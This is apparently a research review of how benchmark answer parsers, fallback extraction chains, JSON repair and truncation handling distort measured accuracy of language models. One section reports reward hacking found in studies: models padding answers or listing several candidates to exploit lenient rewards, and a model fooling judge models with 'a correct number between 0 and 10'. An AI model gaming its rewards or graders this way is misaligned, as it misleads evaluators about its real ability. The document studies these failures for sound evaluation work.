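| GPT OSS 20B | 3 | 14 | 62 | 47 | 50 | 9 | 14 | 72 |
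| GPT OSS 120B | 0 | 5 | 78 | 49 | 68 | 13 | 70 | 79 |

The last row, for GPT OSS 120B, is the oddest. This open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI has the best scores of all 15 models on reachability and action reachability, and is second to o1-preview on next action. Yet it got none of the applicability questions right and only about 5% of the justification questions. It picks a good next action 78% of the time, so it must usually be able to identify at least one possible action.

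Real inability could explain part of this. Listing every possible action is harder than finding one, and the exact-set rule gives no credit for a list with even one mistake. If a model recognised each possible action with probability 0.95 and never added a wrong one, it would complete a list of three 86% of the time, a list of ten 60% of the time, and a list of 66, the average for an ALFWorld question, 3% of the time.

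But visitall and goldminer have fewer than three on average, and grid has four. Of the 30 questions in these domains, o1-preview got 28 right and GPT OSS 120B got none. The exact-set rule also does not apply to justification, where any properly shortened plan that still works is correct.

The token limit is another possible explanation. The two GPT OSS models had a cap of 4,000 tokens, while the others had 1,000, and Kokel and colleagues note that the extra tokens did not improve performance. Checking dozens of actions one by one takes a lot of text, and a response that hit the cap before its final answer could yield an empty list, which would not show up as a parsing error. However, the model did well on reachability, which can also require long reasoning, and this weakens the explanation.

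The stop strings include a blank line, which could also affect list questions more than single-answer questions. A model asked for one action may simply write it, but a model asked for a list may first write "The applicable actions are:" and leave a blank line. Generation would then stop before the list, and the parser would again return an empty list without an error.

Text after the answer may also explain the pattern in the table. If a model gives its answer and then comments on it in the same paragraph, the rule for a single action ignores the comment, but the rule for a list continues parsing and adds any action the comment mentions. This would lower the scores for applicability and justification but not for next action.

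The published scores cannot show which of these happened, but the stored responses could. Empty lists would point to the token limit or the stop strings, extra actions to the parser, and clean but incomplete lists to the model.

DeepSeek R1's scores raise a similar question. It scores below V3 on six of the eight tasks, even though DeepSeek trained it from the same base model to reason at length. It was capped at 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model.

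On validation, o1-preview scored 26% and the smaller o1 mini 78%. Kokel and colleagues found that 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one, some too high and some too low, so about 90% of its answers were either right or off by one. Counting from one instead of zero would produce only answers that are too high. Miscounting could produce both kinds of error, and so could a parser that takes the first number from an explanation, as in the two validation examples above. They also found that several models favoured the answers 1, 10 and 100. A numbered list at the start of a response could explain the 1s, but not the 10s and 100s.

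On the next-action task, o1-preview got only one of ten questions right in the grippers domain, which Kokel and colleagues regard as easy, but at least eight of ten in each of the other 12 domains. Choosing at random among the possible actions in grippers would get 20% right. Every other large model also did poorly there. When strong models score below chance in one domain, a possible cause worth checking is that they write some name or argument in a way the parser or validator does not recognise.

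### Lenient parsing and lenient scoring

ACPBench Hard uses a lenient parser, which accepts answers written in varied ways, but its scoring on applicability is strict and requires the whole answer to be right. A response can therefore lose the whole point if the parser misreads a single remark.

Kokel and colleagues also tried a less strict score for this task, based on Jaccard similarity. For the set A of extracted actions and the set B of right ones, this is the number of actions in both sets divided by the number in either:

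J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They describe the score as giving credit for part of the right list while still requiring the model not to make up actions. Plain Jaccard similarity is more forgiving, since it also gives partial credit to a list with wrong actions in it. For the ferry question with two right actions, the three rules compare as follows:

| What the parser extracts | Exact set | Partial lists, nothing made up | Plain Jaccard |
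|---|---|---|---|
| Both right actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only `(sail l0 l1)` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both right actions and a remark in brackets | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| `(debark c2 l0 sail l0 l1)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The less strict score raised o1-preview from 44% to 57% and Mixtral 8x22B from 10% to 38%, the largest gain of any model. The scores for individual domains suggest that answers with made-up actions received no credit. In the ferry domain, o1-preview scored 0.5 under both rules, so its five failed answers earned nothing. Under plain Jaccard similarity, that would have happened only if none of the five contained a correct action.

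These gains show that many answers were incomplete, at least as the parser extracted them, but not how many the parser misread. Under the changed scoring rule, an answer loses only part of a point, instead of the whole point, when the parser drops an action, but it may still lose the whole point when the parser invents one.

The scoring rule should depend on how a planner would use the answer. Kokel and colleagues explain that a planner working from an incomplete list of actions may miss some solutions, but those it finds will still work, so they consider made-up actions a worse fault than missing ones. They see no usable partial answer for progression, because a partly correct list of effects leads to a wrong state.

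### Newer results and another way of reading

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,040 questions on newer open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test the leading commercial models, so the scores do not show the best that models could do in 2026.

They also read the answers differently. After a model finished reasoning, they asked it to extract its final answer in a short second turn with reasoning switched off. In another set-up, the model worked as an agent that kept notes in files and wrote only its final answer to a separate file, which went straight to the validator. Both methods keep most of the explanation away from the scoring step, so remarks in brackets and rejected actions are less likely to end up in the answer. However, in the second turn the model could give an answer that its reasoning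 did not reach. The token limits for reasoning were also much higher, at 8,192 to 32,768 depending on the model.

The table compares the best score for each task from Kokel and colleagues with two of the newer models, both using step-by-step reasoning:

| Task | Best earlier score | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 44% (o1-preview) | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Progression | 89% (o1-preview) | 76.2% | 77.7% |
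| Validation | 78% (o1 mini) | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Reachability | 68% (GPT OSS 120B) | 56.9% | 46.9% |
| Landmarks | 56% (o1-preview) | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| Action reachability | 13% (GPT OSS 120B) | 6.9% | 7.7% |

The validation task stands out because two fairly small models reached 93% on it, while o1-preview had scored 26%. The models, prompts, token limits and method of reading answers all differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the parser's effect, but it makes it more plausible that the earlier evaluation misread some answers.

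The results on the Justification task support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each task's difficulty from all their runs. They found Justification the easiest of the eight tasks and call it near-trivial. That is hard to reconcile with GPT OSS 120B's score of 5%, since the model did well on tasks they found much harder. They did not test GPT OSS, but their result strengthens the case for examining how the harness cut the model's lists and how the parser read them.

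Applicability, by contrast, stayed difficult. Letting Qwen3.5 27B analyse its failures and try again raised its score only to 46.9%. Averaged over the models and set-ups compared, accuracy was 15.5% on the open-ended questions and about 79% on the multiple-choice version. Some of that gap could come from reading errors, since a single letter is easier to extract than a list, but recognising one possible action among four is also much easier than finding them all. Huang and colleagues found that most of Qwen3.5 27B's failures in the agent set-up, where the validator read the answer file directly, were wrong or incomplete answers, including lists that missed some possible actions.

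## Choosing among several answers in one response

A model often names several possible answers before settling on one, and it may keep writing afterwards, so a parser needs a rule for choosing among them. When a task asks for a single action, fact or number, the ACPBench Hard grammar takes the first match. Other parsers take the last match or the match after a phrase such as "final answer", and some accept a response if the right answer appears anywhere in it.

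### Four rules and the responses they misread

In the next-action question with the empty ferry at l1, the right answer is `(board c3 l1)`. A tempting wrong answer is `(sail l1 l0)`, which leaves c3 behind. Each rule misreads some responses to this question in both directions (the examples are invented):

| Rule | Right answer scored wrong | Wrong answer scored right |
|---|---|---|
| First match | "`(sail l1 l0)` would fetch c0. No, c3 has to board first: `(board c3 l1)`." | "`(board c3 l1)`? No, c0 is waiting at l0, so `(sail l1 l0)`." |
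| Last match | "`(board c3 l1)`. After that comes `(sail l1 l0)`." | "`(sail l1 l0)`. It is too early for `(board c3 l1)`." |
| First match after "Final answer:" | "Final answer: instead of `(sail l1 l0)`, do `(board c3 l1)`." | "Final answer: `(board c3 l1)`. Wait, c0 is at l0, so it must be `(sail l1 l0)`." |
| Right answer anywhere | "Load car c3 at l1." | "`(sail l1 l0)`, not `(board c3 l1)`." |

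In the first row, the model retracts its first answer, but the parser scores it anyway. The last rule wrongly rejects an answer only if the search does not match the model's wording.

Numbers cause more trouble than bracketed actions because they also appear in ordinary prose. Suppose the right answer to a plan-validation question is 4, counting from zero. If a model writes "Of the 12 actions, number 4 fails", a first-match parser reads 12 and a last-match parser reads 4. If it writes "Number 4 is the first of the 12 actions to fail", the first-match parser reads 4 and the last-match parser reads 12. First match can also hide a counting mistake. A model that counts from one might write "The first 4 actions work and number 5 fails", and the parser would read 4 and mark the wrong answer, 5, as correct.

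Taking the last match suits models that reason before they answer, since the conclusion usually comes at the end. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five extraction rules on multiple-choice questions, all designed to take the last match so that a model could correct itself. The rules still gave different results. For one response from Qwen3-32B, one rule found no answer, another took a letter from the middle of the reasoning, a third returned the text of an option instead of its letter, and a fourth found the right letter. The fifth took the last stand-alone capital letter, which was the "C" of a unit of measurement in the option's text.

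### When the model keeps writing after its answer

Taking the last match fails if anything that looks like an answer follows the real one. *vSkipper* (2026), a study of speeding up models by skipping some of their layers, gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The modified model sometimes wrote "#### 594", where "####" marks the answer, and then "Confidence: 95%" on the next line, so the last-number rule extracted 95 instead of 594.

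Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, traced a much larger loss to text after the answer. After they trained a model on a further 200 billion tokens, its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its accuracy on the other, a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, fell from 47.3% to 25.1%. They then compared the full response with the filtered text, which the harness extracts for scoring, on 5,545 BBH items that were multiple-choice or had a fixed set of possible answers.

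| | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text begins with the right answer | 50.39% | 69.25% |
| Share of those that the scorer accepted | 99.82% | 37.34% |
| Share of those with extra text after the answer | 0.18% | 62.66% |

After the extra training, the filtered text began with the right answer more often, but the scorer required an exact match and rejected most of these answers because of the text that followed them. The filtered text began correctly for 69.25% of all items, but the scorer accepted only 25.9% of all items (the product of the first two rows).

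Some of the rejections were correct. In one published example, the right answer is (A) and the filtered text is "(A) and (B)", which begins with the right answer without choosing it. But in about 60% of cases, the extra text started with the marker that opens a web page in the training data, because the model had finished its answer and gone on to write a new document. This happened because the extra training gave the model no feedback on predicting the end-of-text marker, so nothing directly trained it to stop. When Li and colleagues restored that feedback and repeated the training on the same data, BBH accuracy rose to 66.4%.

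A parser could have recovered many of these answers without retraining. Cutting each response at the web-page marker would have removed the extra text in about 60% of the affected cases. Taking the first option label in the filtered text would have worked for many of the rest, though it would also have accepted "(A) and (B)" as (A). Taking the last label instead would have meant searching the unwanted web page for an answer.

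### Chains of fallbacks

*zip2zip++* (2026), a study of compressing the text that models read and write, shows that both strict and loose rules can fail on GSM8K. An unmodified Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% under a strict rule that required the "####" marker and 75% under a looser rule. For another model, 275 of 1,319 responses had a feature that made the last-number rule fail. That model scored 49% under the last-number rule and 66% under the strict rule.

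Many evaluators therefore try several rules in order, from the strictest to the loosest, until one finds an answer. *zip2zip++* takes the number after the marker if there is one, and otherwise the last number. *vSkipper* does the same because the two rules, used separately, disagreed on whether its modified model was better than the original. The last-number rule made the modified model look 5.5 points worse because it misread the confidence lines. The strict rule made it look 5.3 points better because the original model often wrote its answers in forms the rule rejected, such as "#### $21". Trying the strict rule first and then the last-number rule handles both formats. This order fails when the strict rule finds a wrong answer and the last-number rule would have found the right one, which happened in at most 0.61% of responses in any set-up.

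The order of the rules matters because a later rule runs only if the earlier ones find nothing. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three rules separately to the same stored responses from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 90.4% with the last number, 87.9% with the number after "####", and 54.6% with a loose pattern that matched certain phrases or an equals sign. An equals sign can appear at any step of a calculation, so if that pattern came early in a chain, it would keep better rules after it from running.

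Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, report how often each rule in their chain supplied the answer. They asked 13 models to choose an option in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and to repeat its full text. The chain first looks for text after "answer is", then for text after "Answer:", then for any option quoted word for word. If all three fail, it takes the last sentence of the response. Each rule uses its last match, and a separate model finds the option closest in meaning to the extracted text. The table gives five of the 13 models, in per cent of responses:

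| Model | "answer is" | "Answer:" | Quoted option | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.57 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82 | 3.42 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 9.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75 | 1.92 | 8.24 | 17.09 |

For ten of the 13 models, the first rule supplied at least 95% of the answers, so the quality of the fallbacks hardly affects their scores. For the last model in the table, more than a quarter of the answers came from a fallback. Comparing the first and last models in the table therefore partly means comparing an explicit answer phrase with a guess based on the last sentence. Nowak and colleagues attribute the two DeepSeek models' failures on the first rule mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces.

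The original MMLU-Pro chain has a riskier last step. It takes the last stand-alone capital letter from A to J, because the test has up to ten options. Suppose a model writes, "Option C cannot be right. I would choose the second one." The first two rules match nothing, and the third returns option I because it matches the pronoun "I".

The last step in a chain of extraction rules can be much less reliable than the first. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of a four-step chain on 500 responses. The first rule, which reads the contents of a LaTeX answer box, handled 68.4% of responses and extracted an incorrect answer from 0.3% of them. The last rule, which looks at the final lines of the response, handled only 4.2% but had an error rate of 8.7%. By these figures, this rule accounts for about a third of all incorrect extractions.

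A chain of extraction rules that ends in a very loose one almost never reports a failure. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) ends its chain with the last number so that the parser can always extract something. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), the strict rule found no answer in 227 to 266 test responses in each of three set-ups, while the last-number rule failed on at most one. The last-number rule recovered many right answers, but the study warns that it can also pick an unrelated number.

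The danger is greatest when a response contains no final answer. In the experiments by Jo and colleagues, between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's responses hit the length limit before the model had finished reasoning. They extracted answers from these responses using the rule that had worked best for each model. For three models, that rule looked for an answer phrase and found nothing in 31% to 55% of the unfinished responses, but 54% to 60% of the answers it did find were right. For the other two, the best rule looked only for letters and found an answer in more than 92% of the unfinished responses. For one of these models, 44% of those answers were right. For the other, 29% were right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

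A parser can also reject ambiguous matches instead of choosing one. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) takes the last match after the word "Answer", but accepts weaker clues, such as a letter in bold type, only if there is exactly one match. This step extracts nothing from a response with two bold letters and no "Answer", which is sensible because the formatting gives no reason to prefer either letter.

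### Accepting the right answer anywhere

*Pixtral 12B* (2024), the technical report on an image-and-text model from Mistral, shows what happens as a parser becomes more lenient. The models it tested are now old, but the experiment isolates the parsing rule well because it re-scores the same responses. The baseline accepts only responses that end with "Final Answer:" and the right answer. Level 1 also accepts "Answer:", and level 2 ignores formatting such as asterisks around that word. Level 3 accepts any response that contains the right answer anywhere. These are the accuracies on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, in per cent:

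| Rule | Llama 3.2 11B | Llama 3.2 90B | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.8 | 33.8 | 41.2 | 81.8 |
| Level 1 | 20.4 | 33.9 | 73.8 | 81.9 |
| Level 2 | 29.9 | 35.6 | 73.8 | 81.9 |
| Level 3 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 82.0 |

Qwen2-VL gained 32.6 points at level 1. This gain is trustworthy because the model marked its answers clearly and only left out the word "Final". Llama 3.2 90B's gain of 43.5 points at level 3 is much harder to interpret. Models were prompted to describe the chart in detail before answering, and a description that lists every value in a chart will often include the right answer. On MMMU, a set of exam questions about images, level 3 raised Llama's score by only 1.0 point over level 2.

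*Pixtral 12B* calls level 3 an upper bound and includes it only for illustration, because it would accept "6000" when the answer is 6. Matching only complete numbers would fix that error, but the parser would still accept "5 or 6". Level 3 is also not a strict upper bound, because it can miss a correct answer written in another form, such as "six".

### Parsers that check whether a candidate could be right

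Some parsers test each candidate against properties that the right answer must have. The benchmark by Srivastava and colleagues consists of 14 simple arithmetic tasks, and its parser checks candidates differently for each one:

| Task | What the parser requires | Wrong answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | "Greater", "less" or "equal" | None that name a relation |
| Finding the largest number | A number from the list | Those that are not in the list |
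| Sorting a list | The same numbers in ascending order | All |
| Dividing | A number within a small tolerance of the true result | All outside the tolerance |
| Finding the median | A number that is not in the list | Those that are in the list |

The sorting check is as strict as comparing the candidate with the answer key, even though it looks like a format check. Srivastava and colleagues prove that any list has exactly one sorted arrangement, so only the right answer can pass. The division check refers directly to the true result.

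Such a check can choose the right answer for the model. Suppose the task is to sort 7, 3 and 5, and a model first writes "The answer is [3, 5, 7]" but then puts [3, 7, 5] in the answer box. The parser tries the box first, but the list in it is not sorted. If the parser then moves on to the next rule, it finds [3, 5, 7] after "The answer is" and returns it. The response is scored as correct, although the model's final answer is wrong.

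With a complete check like this one, a response passes if any candidate the parser tries is right. If a response contains k candidates and each has an independent probability p of being right, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a response contains four candidate answers, each independently correct with probability 0.3, a parser that accepts any correct candidate will mark the response correct with probability 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a parser that picks one by its position. Candidates from one response tend to share the same mistakes, so the actual gain would usually be smaller.

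The check does not change the score if the parser has already chosen one candidate and counts a failure as a wrong answer, because a badly sorted list scores 0 whether the parser or the validator rejects it. Srivastava and colleagues give two different accounts of what their parser does when a candidate fails the check. In their written procedure it tries looser rules, but in their pseudocode it stops and returns no answer.

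Measured accuracy also depends on whether the evaluator counts unparsed responses. Srivastava and colleagues write that they exclude these responses from the accuracy calculation, but their pseudocode counts every response. If an evaluator combined the sorting check with that exclusion, it would drop every wrong list from the total, and any model that sorted at least one list correctly would score 100%.

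A check does little harm if right and wrong answers pass it equally often, even when the parser tries several candidates. The comparison check accepts all three relations, so it meets this condition. The median check can reject right answers because it discards numbers that appear in the list, and the median of a list with an odd number of elements always does. The benchmark's lists have even lengths (8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers), which mostly avoids the problem.

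A check that has little effect in one task can supply the answer in another. A parser for the ferry domain might accept only actions that are possible in the current state. In the next-action question, this would discard a remark such as `(see above)` but leave three candidates: boarding c2, boarding c3 and sailing to l0. In the applicability task, a model could list all 82 candidate actions, and the parser would remove the impossible ones and return a perfect answer.

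### Gaining by listing several answers

Any rule that accepts the right answer anywhere in a response rewards a model for naming more candidates. A response that mentions all four options of a multiple-choice question would always pass. A model can learn to do this without planning to if its training rewards it.

*ZeroSearch* (2025), a method for training models to search for information, describes this happening in early experiments. The model wrote very long answers, which raised the chance that they included the right one. *ZeroSearch* calls its reward at that point "exact match", but extra words would make a true exact match fail. The behaviour makes sense only if the reward accepted answers that contained the right one. The final version used an F1 score, which counts the words that the answer and the reference share and penalises extra words:

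F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

This reduces the benefit of listing several answers, but listing can still raise the score. Suppose the right answer is a two-word name, and a model assigns equal probability to two such names, one of them correct. If it picks one at random, it scores 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. If it writes both, it always scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. Under exact match, writing both would score 0.

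Experiments have given conflicting results on whether F1 or exact match is the better training reward. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), the model trained with F1 gave longer answers than the one trained with exact match (mean length 2.85 against 2.42), and its final scores were worse on both measures. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that F1 worked better than exact match and better than a reward that only required the right answer to appear in the model's answer.

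An answer can be longer without containing several guesses. In *SanSi* (2026), training raised the share of answers that contained the right answer plus extra words from 2.0% to 17.5%. The extra words were often harmless details, such as the year in "Dr. Socrates (1935)", and a grader judged at most 0.7% of all answers to be hedged.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence, although its models listed reasons instead of answers. The task was to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request by citing the relevant features out of ten. A program could determine exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could train a model on a flawed reward while tracking its true score. One flawed reward measured only recall, the share of the relevant features that the model cited, and did not penalise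 irrelevant ones.

After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.974 on the flawed reward, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.692, and the number of features it cited had risen from 6.1 to 7.4. Training on the exact reward from the same starting point raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The flawed-reward result comes from a single run and the drop in true score is small, but the gap between that score and the one from exact training is large. A second reward that also ignored irrelevant features led to the same padding, and the model still padded its answers when Arunkumar and colleagues tested it on 14 real policies.

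The problem also occurs when a language model is the judge. In pilot training for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a model learned to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some judge models accepted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared types of verifier in mathematics training, using GPT-4o's judgements as the reference. The reward from one fine-tuned judge model diverged from the reference, while the rule-based verifier's reward did not.

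A model gains little by listing several answers on ACPBench Hard, because the grammar parses only the first answer in single-answer tasks, and one extra action makes the response to an applicability question wrong.

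## Repairing malformed and cut-off responses

When a parser repairs a response by adding a bracket, filling in a default value or substituting a different name, the score depends partly on a guess about the intended answer. Lark can insert missing tokens, and several other libraries repair JSON, a common data format that puts lists in square brackets and named fields in curly ones. The repairs below are ordered roughly from least to most risky.

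### Wrappers and missing brackets

Models often put an answer inside a code block or bold type, or after an introductory sentence. Removing this wrapper adds no text, so it is closer to token dropping than to repair, but repair libraries usually do it in the same pass. Removal is safe only if the wrapper doesn't change the answer's meaning. In `~~(sail l1 l0)~~ (board c3 l1)`, the tildes mark crossed-out text, so a parser that strips them and takes the first action returns the one the model crossed out.

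The JavaScript library *jsonrepair* also strips ellipses, according to its Best of JS page. If a model lists two of three possible actions and ends with "...", removing the dots makes the incomplete list look finished.

Ignoring the text around an answer can change measured accuracy a lot. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a model had to label claims true or false in JSON, and a strict parser rejected 3,599 of its 6,175 responses. Most of the rejected responses contained a valid label, typically followed by a paragraph of reasoning. Taking the first valid label reduced the failures to 115 and raised accuracy from 85.68% to 90.17%. The lower figure must exclude the rejected responses, since they made up 58.3% of the total. But on claims that stayed true after the study altered them, average accuracy fell from 79.05% to 71.50%, because the strict parser had been filtering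 out wrong answers.

Closing an open bracket assumes that the model had finished what was inside it. That is fairly safe for `(sail l0 l1`, since sailing takes exactly two locations and the ferry domain has only l0 and l1. It is less safe for `(on c1` in a question with 20 cars, because the model may have been writing `(on c12)`. Similarly, a number in a response that breaks off at `{"index": 1` could have continued to 12.

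The parser also has to determine where a missing bracket belongs. Suppose a model merges the two lists of a progression answer into `[(empty-ferry), (at c2 l1), (on c2)]`. The list could be split in four places, and only a split after the second fact gives the right answer, but nothing in the response indicates where to split it.

### Completing broken JSON

PyPI's *json_repair* page describes a Python library that repairs text only if the standard JSON reader fails. It can fill in a missing value with an empty string or null ("no value"), on the assumption that the default will not be mistaken for an answer. In Python, null becomes `None`, and None is the right answer to some ACPBench Hard questions. If an evaluator asked for those answers in JSON and a response broke off at `{"answer": `, the library could supply null, and a careless comparison would score it as right.

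An evaluator can also give json_repair a schema, which describes the fields and values that the JSON should contain. In "salvage" mode, which is still in beta, the library can fill a missing required field with the first value the schema allows. On a multiple-choice test with options A to D, this could turn every response without an answer into an A, although the documentation describes such values as safe. If the right answers are spread evenly, about a quarter of these responses would be scored as right.

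Discarding the broken part instead of completing it also has risks. Salvage mode drops list items that it cannot repair. In PyPI's example, the second of two items has the score "N/A" where the schema requires a number. Dropping that item leaves a valid list but hides that the model gave no usable score for it.

Some repairs change values that were readable but wrong. *GutenOCR* (2026), a study of models that read documents and mark where the text is, runs responses through json_repair and then moves any coordinates outside the image to its edge. This shrinks a box that extends past the image, and the smaller box may match the correct one better than the box the model drew.

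### Lists that have lost an item

When a question asks for many answers at once, the parser has to match each answer to its item. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used a single prompt to ask models to rate how 40 gains and losses of money would feel and return a numbered list. If a partly numbered list had the wrong length, they discarded it so that ratings could not shift unnoticed onto the wrong items.

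Suppose a model has to rate gains of £1, £2, £5 and £10, and returns only 20, 35 and 45. A parser that fills the items in order and leaves the last one blank is correct only if the model stopped early. If the model skipped £5 instead, the parser gives that item the rating meant for £10. In a list of 40, one early omission could shift nearly every rating. Counting the ratings does not catch every case, because a model that skips one item and repeats another still returns the right number.

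Marks and Vollberg's rule of discarding a whole list of 40 for one omission apparently removed nothing from their main data. That data lacked 33 ratings and 39 choices in total, but discarding even one list would have removed at least 40 ratings or 45 choices.

Asking the model to name the item beside each answer makes it easier to match answers to items. QSTN, a program for giving surveys to language models, matches grouped answers to questions by name and records an error for an unrecognized name. In salvage mode, json_repair can instead turn an unnamed list into named fields by assigning the names in order. If a progression answer gave the negative effects first, both lists would get the wrong label.

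### Names that nearly match

Replacing an unknown name with the nearest known one assumes that the model made a slip in spelling or copying. *BAIT* (2026) asks models to copy out passages from news articles that could bias a reader. If the copied text is not in the article, the parser looks for a similar passage and accepts it if the similarity, as measured by Python's difflib library, is at least 0.80:

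similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of characters that match, and T is the total number of characters in both texts. The threshold suits long quotations with small copying errors, but *BAIT* reports a few wrong matches, such as a quotation in which the model had changed a time expression. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to correct typos and even factual errors as they copy, so a mismatch may be a correction.

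The same threshold would be useless for planning. `(board c3 l1)` and `(board c2 l1)` agree in 12 of 13 characters, which gives a similarity of 24/26 (about 0.92), but only one of them is the right next action. Comparing single names is no better. A model might answer the question about the full ferry with `(debark c25 l0)` and `(sail l0 l1)`. There is no c25, and the nearest names are c2 and c5, both with a similarity of exactly 0.80. If the parser picks c2, it replaces the nonexistent car with the correct one and the response scores 1.

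How much repair can change measured accuracy depends on how often models return names outside the allowed list. *Zero-MELO* (2026) measured this for two older commercial models labeling gestures in video clips. The models returned at least one unlisted label for 0.79% to 7.89% of clips, even though the prompt required the exact names.

### Placeholders copied from the prompt

A response can also be well-formed and contain no answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name an example of each of many categories, such as a city or a tree, and reply in one of several formats. One prompt asked for square brackets, "like [answer]". Some models copied the placeholder or the category and returned, for example, `[city]`. A parser that strips the brackets gets "city", which looks like an ordinary one-word answer.

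Parikh measured how unusual each model's answers were as −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of the other models' answers that were the same. An answer with a share of one in eight scores 3 bits. Few models answer "city", so an echoed placeholder would look highly original. Parikh therefore dropped echoes as failed responses. Most were in the square-bracket and CSV formats, and removing them reduced square brackets' apparent gain in originality from 0.16 to 0.13 bits, too little to change the conclusion. A minor drawback is that the rule rejects "word" as an answer to one prompt, "Pick a word", where it is permissible.

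ACPBench Hard could have the same problem, because its questions list forms such as `(at ?obj ?loc)`. If a model copies this form, the printed grammar discards the question marks and returns `(at obj loc)`. In the reachability task, Kokel and colleagues' validator runs a planner on any fact that is not among its stored answers, and scores the fact as right if no plan can make it true. No plan can make `(at obj loc)` true, because those objects do not exist. The copied form would therefore score 1, unless the program checks the names first or the stored set is empty, in which case the right answer is None.

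### A list cut off at the length limit

Consider an applicability question about the empty ferry at l1, where the three possible actions are `(board c2 l1)`, `(board c3 l1)` and `(sail l1 l0)`. A model writes the first two and then reaches its length limit at one of four points. The table shows what the validator would give after two kinds of repair:

| Text after the first two actions | Parser closes the bracket | Parser discards the unfinished action |
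|---|---|---|
| `(sail l1 l0` | Three right actions: 1 | Two right actions: 0 |
| `(sail l1` | Two right actions and `(sail l1)`: 0 | Two right actions: 0 |
| `(sail l1 l0) (board c0` | Three right actions and `(board c0)`: 0 | Three right actions: 1 |
| Nothing | Two right actions: 0 | Two right actions: 0 |

Whether these scores are errors depends on what the model would have written next. In the first row, discarding the action causes a false rejection if only the bracket was missing. In the second row, both repairs cause a false rejection if the next word was going to be l0. The third row contains a false acceptance. Car c0 is at l0 and cannot board, but the parser discards the model's mistake and returns a perfect list.

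Without repair, the printed grammar returns no answer in the first three rows and accepts the partial list in the last row as complete. A JSON list ends with a bracket, so a parser can at least detect when the list is incomplete.

False acceptances should be rare under the exact-set rule, because the cut has to fall after the last right action and before the model completes a wrong one. Most partial lists score 0 whether the parser closes them or rejects them. For these, the repair mainly changes the record from an unparsed response to a wrong answer, so the evaluator may conclude that the model overlooked some actions when in fact it reached its output limit. With partial credit, the repair also changes the score, since the two right actions would earn 2/3 if the parser closed the list and 0 if it rejected the response.

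Cutting text short can cause errors in both directions. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the evaluation software shortened some answers or reference texts before a language model judged them. Judging 449 of these again with the fuller text changed 52 verdicts, 19 from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong.

Cutting off many responses does not always lower the score. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same responses from five models. In one test, 248 of 348 responses reached the 40-token limit and 60 reached the 256-token limit, but 84 were right at every length. An evaluator can make the same check on ACPBench Hard by rerunning the questions whose responses were cut off with a higher limit. The sampling temperature is 0, so each new response should begin as before and show how the model would have finished.

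### Truncation repair in a Japanese clinical study

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) trained nine language models to find medical terms in case reports and return them as a JSON list. The study trained each model three times and tested each trained version on 433 sentences, which gave 11,691 responses at each length setting. When a list broke off, the parser kept the complete entries, discarded the unfinished one and closed the list.

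| | 900-token limit | Limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete lists | 9,449 | 11,590 |
| Repaired lists | 2,233 | 92 |
| Unreadable responses | 9 | 9 |
| F1 of the eight larger models | 0.817–0.830 | 0.882–0.914 |

The F1 scores changed along with the number of repairs. F1 combines precision, the share of listed terms that are right, with recall, the share of right terms that the model lists. Han and colleagues compared the models with two systems based on BERT, an older kind of language model that labels the words in a sentence instead of writing a list. The BERT systems scored 0.836 and 0.841. The eight larger models scored slightly below both at 900 tokens and above both at the higher limits, so which approach scored better depended on the length limit.

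The terms in the repaired lists were mostly correct, but many were missing. For the eight larger models, precision on the sentences with cut-off responses was 0.89 to 0.91, but recall was only 0.57 to 0.59, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 on the other sentences. The sentences with cut-off responses were also harder, with about 80 terms each instead of 18. That explains only a small part of the gap in recall, because one BERT system's recall fell only from 0.848 to 0.798 on nearly the same sentences.

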